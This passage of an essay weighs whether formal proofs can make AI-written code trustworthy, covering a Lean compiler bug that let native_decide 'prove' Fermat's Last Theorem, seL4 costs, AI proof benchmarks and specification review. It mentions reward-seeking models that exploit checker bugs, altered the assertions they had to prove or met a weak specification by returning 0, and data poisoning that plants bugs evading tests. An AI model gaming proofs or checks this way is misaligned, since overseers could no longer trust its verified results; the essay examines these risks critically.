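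| Source of the error | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Interface between the verified code and the rest of the system, such as the network or files | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

They found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered. Such mistakes had been common in unverified distributed systems, so the proofs did help, but faults in the interfaces could still crash a server. The samples are small, and people wrote the systems by hand. The two lean-zip bugs fit the same pattern. One was in unverified code at the edge of the program, and the other was in the software the program runs on.

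### What the 2026 Lean bug affected

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean apparently accepting a few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*). Anthropic's genuine formal proof of the theorem has 13 million lines. The short proof exploited a bug in a function that extracts part of a string.

Lean has two ways to work out the value of such a function. It can apply the function's logical definition, which is what proofs normally rely on, or it can compile the function and run it. When asked for a one-byte piece at an absurdly large position, the two disagreed. By the definition, the result is the empty string, because the original string ends long before that position. The compiled code returned the whole original string. The fake proof uses this in three steps:

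1. The logical definition shows that the piece is the empty string.
2. A command called native_decide runs the compiled code and reports that the same piece is "a truly marvelous proof".
3. The empty string therefore equals a string that is not empty. This is a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

When a proof uses native_decide, Lean adds the compiled program's answer as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without checking. The bug therefore made these proofs unreliable, because someone could use it to prove anything. The kernel itself worked correctly, so ordinary Lean proofs were unaffected. Compiled programs that called the function with such a position could also behave differently from what had been proved about them. Trail of Bits found the bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and version 4.34.0-rc1 contains the fix.

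An honest author would be unlikely to stumble on this contradiction. An AI system that earns a reward whenever Lean accepts its proof has a reason to look for one, much as the models in the previous section altered the assertions they had to prove. Proofs have a simple defence, because the command "#print axioms" lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and here the list included the one that native_decide had added. A running program has no such list, because every compiled Lean program depends on the compiler and the runtime, however carefully its authors proved their theorems.

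## The argument that proof can make machine-written code trustworthy

Some computer scientists expect AI to make proof an ordinary part of programming, even though a specification can fail to capture the intent and a proof can fail to cover the running system. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Programmers could then ignore AI-written code, as they now ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. De Moura adds that someone who tampers with a model's training data could make it write bugs designed to evade a known set of tests, whereas a specification defines correct behaviour independently of the AI.

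Neither of them sets the argument out in steps, but it needs four premises:

1. AI makes proofs cheap.
2. A specification is easier for people to review than the code.
3. People can make the specification match their intent.
4. Formal languages can express the requirements that matter.

If all four hold, people can trust code that nobody has read, provided the trusted base is sound too.

### Premise 1: AI makes proofs cheap

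Proving a program correct used to take far more work than writing it. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, whose developers completed a correctness proof in 2009. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years, roughly ten times the effort of designing and writing the kernel. Kleppmann calculates that this is half a person-day for every line of kernel code. A proof for a second kernel would have taken less work, because about nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries. The team estimated that it would take six person-years. Even so, Kleppmann argues, bugs in most software cost less than such a proof, and much of the cost of bugs falls on users, not on the developers who would pay for the proof.

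ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes what AI has changed. The blog's author, Adam Langley, wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a widely used compression format. The format relies on a table of numbered states. Each state stands for a symbol and tells the decompressor how many bits to read next. The decompressor adds those bits to the state's baseline number to get the next state. In Langley's example with 16 states, a symbol called B has five of them:

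| State for B | Bits to read | Baseline | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 to 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 12 to 15 |

Every next state from 0 to 15 appears exactly once in the last column. Langley stated this as a theorem about every table the program builds, for every symbol with a non-zero probability. The theorem also requires the table to have the right size, each symbol to have the right number of states, and every next state to exist. Several language models could prove the theorem in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

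The theorem covers only one function of the decompressor, so these 20 minutes are not comparable with seL4's 20 person-years. The models also had to change Langley's code to make it easier to reason about. Langley's decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one, and the code is unpublished.

Larger tests point the same way. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the success rate on the vericoding benchmark's Lean tasks was only 27% when the benchmark came out in 2025. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system in which copies of Claude Fable 5 pass parts of a proof to further copies. The hardest proofs took more than 300 copies. EasyProver proved or disproved all 189 VERINA tasks and 597 of 600 proof tasks from an industrial collection. The benchmarks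 differ, so the figures don't measure the rate of progress, but the improvement is large.

Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder test from Rust programs that an AI had written for programming exercises. A proof about such a program must handle details that a mathematical version leaves out, such as numbers growing too large for their storage. Given 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 (52.7%). The collection deliberately includes false statements, which no system can prove, so EasyProver's success rate on the true ones was probably higher.

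AI can also help prove difficult algorithms correct when a person guides the work. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports on more than thirty examples, developed with Claude Code in a process that includes human review. One is the Hopcroft–Tarjan algorithm, which decides whether a network stays connected after losing any two nodes.

Whole systems are harder to verify. Livshits points out in *The Specification Spectrum* that notable Lean projects such as Amazon's Cedar run to tens of thousands of lines and still need careful human guidance. Langley also warns that the effort may grow faster than the program, because changing one strongly specified part can force changes in many others.

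De Moura expects to avoid this by building systems from verified components. If each component provably meets its contract, and the contracts fit together, nobody has to prove everything again for the whole system. But participants in the seminar that Chechik and colleagues report on still considered it an open question how to combine partial guarantees about components into one about the system. The evidence therefore supports the claim that proofs take little effort for functions and single algorithms, but not yet for large systems.

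### Premise 2: a specification is easier to review than the code

For some programs this is plainly true. The Dafny contract for sorting has two postconditions, whether the program takes ten lines or a thousand. lean-zip's round-trip theorem fits on one line.

De Moura suggests a way to get a short specification even when no neat formula exists. The user and the AI first write a slow program that is obviously correct, then the AI writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same result. For sorting, the slow program could repeatedly take out the smallest remaining number:

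for every list s, fast(s) = slow(s)

A specification that requires the same output as a slow program determines the result for every input, so it can't be too weak by accident if the slow program is right. It can be too strict, though. If a user wants any route under ten kilometres, requiring the same route as a slow route-finder rejects every other acceptable route.

seL4 is a harder case. Its main specification has 4,900 lines, and in the same notation it would be about a third as long as the C code. The team wrote it in four person-months, compared with over two person-years for the kernel and its prototype. This supports Kleppmann's claim that writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof. But a reviewer wants to know whether reading the specification is easier than reading the code, and a third of a kernel is still a lot to read. The team also made about 300 changes to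 it during the proof, around half of them because of mistakes in the design.

Livshits goes further, arguing that a full formal specification for a messy real-world application is often "significantly harder and longer" than the program itself. Programmers who write code by hand work out what they want as they go, whereas a specification requires them to decide everything in advance. Livshits gives no measurements, and the seL4 kernel doesn't fit the claim, but kernels are unusually tidy. An online shop, with its discounts, refunds and tax rules, may well fit it better.

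A defender can reply that people don't have to review all of a full specification. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, proved a confidentiality theorem about seL4's specification and then used the existing correctness proof to transfer it to the C code. This took about 41 person-months. They estimated that a direct proof about the code would take at least 20 person-years. A reviewer who cares only about confidentiality can concentrate on that theorem and its assumptions.

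Lahiri generalises this into a spectrum of specifications, from which a team chooses according to how much reliability it needs:

| Specification | Example | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | For [1,2,3,2,4], the result is [1,3,4] | Run the program on that input |
| Code contracts | Every number in the result occurs once in the input | Check the condition each time the program runs |
| Logical contracts | The Dafny contract for sorting | Prove it for every input |
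| Domain-specific languages | A complete description of a network message format | Generate the program from it |

In the last row, the code is generated from the specification, so there is no separate program to compare with it. Lahiri describes a system called 3DGen, whose AI agents turned the English documents for 20 network formats into specifications in such a language. A verified tool then produced the code that reads the messages. Reviewers can ignore this code, but only because the language is limited to one narrow kind of program. Partial specifications can be written for almost any program, and they can still be useful. On a collection of real bugs in Java projects, AI-written postconditions caught one in eight, leaving the rest to other methods.

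Length alone is a poor measure of how easy a specification is to review. At the seminar, Shahar Maoz presented an experiment in which 181 people answered questions about logical formulas. Removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped them most. The experiment didn't compare formulas with code.

Langley's theorem, for example, takes about ten lines, but it applies only when the function returns a table, so a function that always reports failure would satisfy it. It also doesn't determine which states belong to which symbol, so a table with the symbols in a different order could meet all four conditions and decode other people's files incorrectly. Langley also tests the function on three sample tables from the format's official description, which rules out constant failure and would probably expose a wrong order. Livshits's example property for sorting has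 a similar gap, since it lacks the second postcondition of the Dafny contract.

### Premise 3: people can make the specification match their intent

Lahiri's point that only the user can judge whether a specification is right counts against this premise. One reply is to ask the user better questions. TiCoder, a system by Lahiri and others, has a language model write several candidate programs and several tests. It runs every test on every candidate and looks for a test that divides them evenly. If p candidates pass and f fail, the test's score is

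min(p, f) / max(p, f)

With five candidates, a test that two pass and three fail scores 2/3. A test that all five pass scores 0, because the user's answer would not eliminate any of them. Suppose the user wants a program that finds the elements two lists share. For the lists [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], some candidates return [2,2] and others return [2]. TiCoder prompts the user to say whether [2,2] is right, and if the user says no, it removes every candidate that returns [2,2]. This is the same idea as learning a temporal formula from the user's verdicts on traces, applied to whole programs.

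In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried this with 15 programmers. Each did three short Python tasks, each with a different assistant. For each task, the assistant had five suggested programs, and the participant had to find the one that was correct. The first assistant displayed all five. The second had the participant approve or reject two tests, and the third had the participant give the correct output of two tests. The second and third assistants then removed the programs that did not match the participant's answers.

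| Assistant | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 328 s | 45 |
| Approve or reject tests | 84% | 284 s | 28 |
| Supply the outputs | 64% | 254 s | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, although nine of the 15 were in academia. Part of the improvement may also have come from guesses, which were more likely to be right because participants who judged the tests correctly had only three or four programs left to compare.

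One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some people would also have approved a test that wrongly said 3. After such an error, TiCoder removes every correct program.

The experimenters also told the participants what each program should do. The study therefore shows that questions help people recognise code that fits a known task, but not that they help people discover requirements they haven't thought of. A few approved tests also don't amount to a full contract.

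In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) have the user confirm the specification itself. Their system, Astrogator, expresses a request in a formal language that resembles English, then checks AI-written code against it. It works for Ansible, a language for setting up computers. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. But a request to "create a file" at some location leaves out the file's owner and contents. Councilman and colleagues therefore expect the specification to accept every program the user would accept and possibly others, so a program could satisfy a confirmed specification and still be one the user would reject.

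An alternative is to let the AI write the specification itself. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-Proof* on 500 real issues in Python projects. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input, which supports the case for proof. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues unaided and 95.1% when given a correct formal specification, but it did no better than unaided when it had to write its own.

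Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. The failures typically constrained only part of the required behaviour. Ma and colleagues also report that 51% of the specifications for resolved issues and 92% for unresolved ones failed the audit. These figures must come from a different count, since they imply that fewer than half passed. On either count, a large share was inadequate. The process that produced the correct specifications had access to the right fix and its tests, which a user with a new problem doesn't have.

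Kleppmann calls errors in translation between English and formal language "a manageable risk", and de Moura expects AI to explain specifications in plain language. The seminar participants were more cautious. Chechik and colleagues report that one working group welcomed language models for writing and explaining specifications but "strongly rejected" using them for verification itself. The group also worried that the code and the specification would share biases if one model wrote both. Non-experts would benefit most from not having to read code, but another group thought it a bad idea for them to describe a field with AI help, since they can't evaluate the result.

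This premise is therefore only partly true. Questions, examples and readable languages can bring a specification closer to the intent, but no proof can show that it matches that intent. Experts working on a well-understood task can get much closer than a beginner who approves an explanation.

### Premise 4: formal languages can express the requirements that matter

Formal requirements can cover more than a function's result. In one of de Moura's examples, an AI rewrites an encryption library, and the new code passes every test. But its execution path depends on bits of the secret key, so someone who measures its running time can learn about the key. The requirement that no branch or memory access depend on the key is precise enough to prove.

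Such a proof needs a model that includes the relevant detail. Klein and colleagues point out that their confidentiality theorem for seL4 gives very little assurance against timing leaks, because none of their models represents time. The theorem also omits most leaks through the processor's caches. They knew of such channels in seL4 when they published the theorem, but they still consider it valuable because it rules out whole classes of attack and lists its assumptions, so a security reviewer knows where to look next.

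Programs that contain a neural network are harder to specify. At the seminar, Matthew Dwyer discussed requirements on systems that process raw sensor data. A contract such as "If there is a pedestrian ahead, brake" needs a precondition that defines which camera images show a pedestrian, and nobody can write that as a formula over millions of pixels. Dwyer proposes training another model to generate suitable images and checking how the system behaves on them. This provides evidence from many realistic cases but doesn't prove that the system behaves correctly in all of them.

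In a separate talk, Ekaterina Komendantskaya pointed out that engineers often know a safety limit even when the network has no specification. If a sensor measures the distance to an obstacle, they can require the car to brake below a given distance. They can also require that a drug dose not exceed a maximum. These requirements work because the program has a number for the quantity being limited.

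The most ambitious version of the argument extends proof from code to an AI's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Max Tegmark, a co-author, describes the version for ordinary software in *Provably Safe AI*: a person writes the specification, the AI writes the code and the proof, and the person runs a small proof checker. Tegmark also conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn more of their knowledge into ordinary code. If so, engineers could replace part of an unspecifiable network with a program they can verify.

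Even a short formula can present this difficulty. Let h mean "someone comes to harm". The requirement G ¬h is as short as the arbiter's G ¬(g1 ∧ g2), but g1 and g2 are values that the arbiter records, while h depends on what happens outside the computer. To use h in a proof, someone has to define harm and model every way the AI's actions could cause it.

Getting the definition right partly depends on values. De Moura makes this point about medical devices and voting systems, and argues that a public specification at least lets people scrutinize the choice. Someone who disagrees with a rule for allocating a scarce treatment can point to the line that contains it. That is better than leaving the rule hidden in code, but the proof doesn't help anyone decide whether the rule is fair.

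The world model raises a different problem, since a proof doesn't cover any route to harm that the model omits. The model doesn't have to be exact, because a proof is still valid if the model allows everything that can happen and some things that can't. Ma and colleagues use this approach for parts of a program they don't verify. They describe each existing function loosely, then run it on many inputs to look for violations of the description. This works for a function that a computer can run thousands of times. For a hospital or a power grid, nobody can try all the relevant situations, and a model loose enough to be safe may allow so much that nothing useful can be proved. Even the seL4 team, which spent years verifying one kernel on a known processor, left time out of its model.

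The fourth premise is therefore true of many software requirements and some physical limits. But nobody has yet written the specification or model that the argument needs to cover harm in general.

### How much of the conclusion survives

Kleppmann's comparison with compilers shows where the conclusion is too strong. People can ignore a compiler's output because the source code already determines what the program does. Most specifications determine only part of what a program does, and the AI chooses the rest. The model that solved the cowbell exercise by returning 0 had a valid proof, although de Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed".

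The comparison works when the specification covers everything the program's users care about, as with a slow reference program or a complete description of a message format. If a person who understands the task has checked such a specification, nobody needs to read the code for errors in its results. For other programs, a proof can replace human review only of the properties in the specification, within the limits of the trusted base. People still have to review the specification, and they need tests, run-time checks or code review for everything it doesn't cover.
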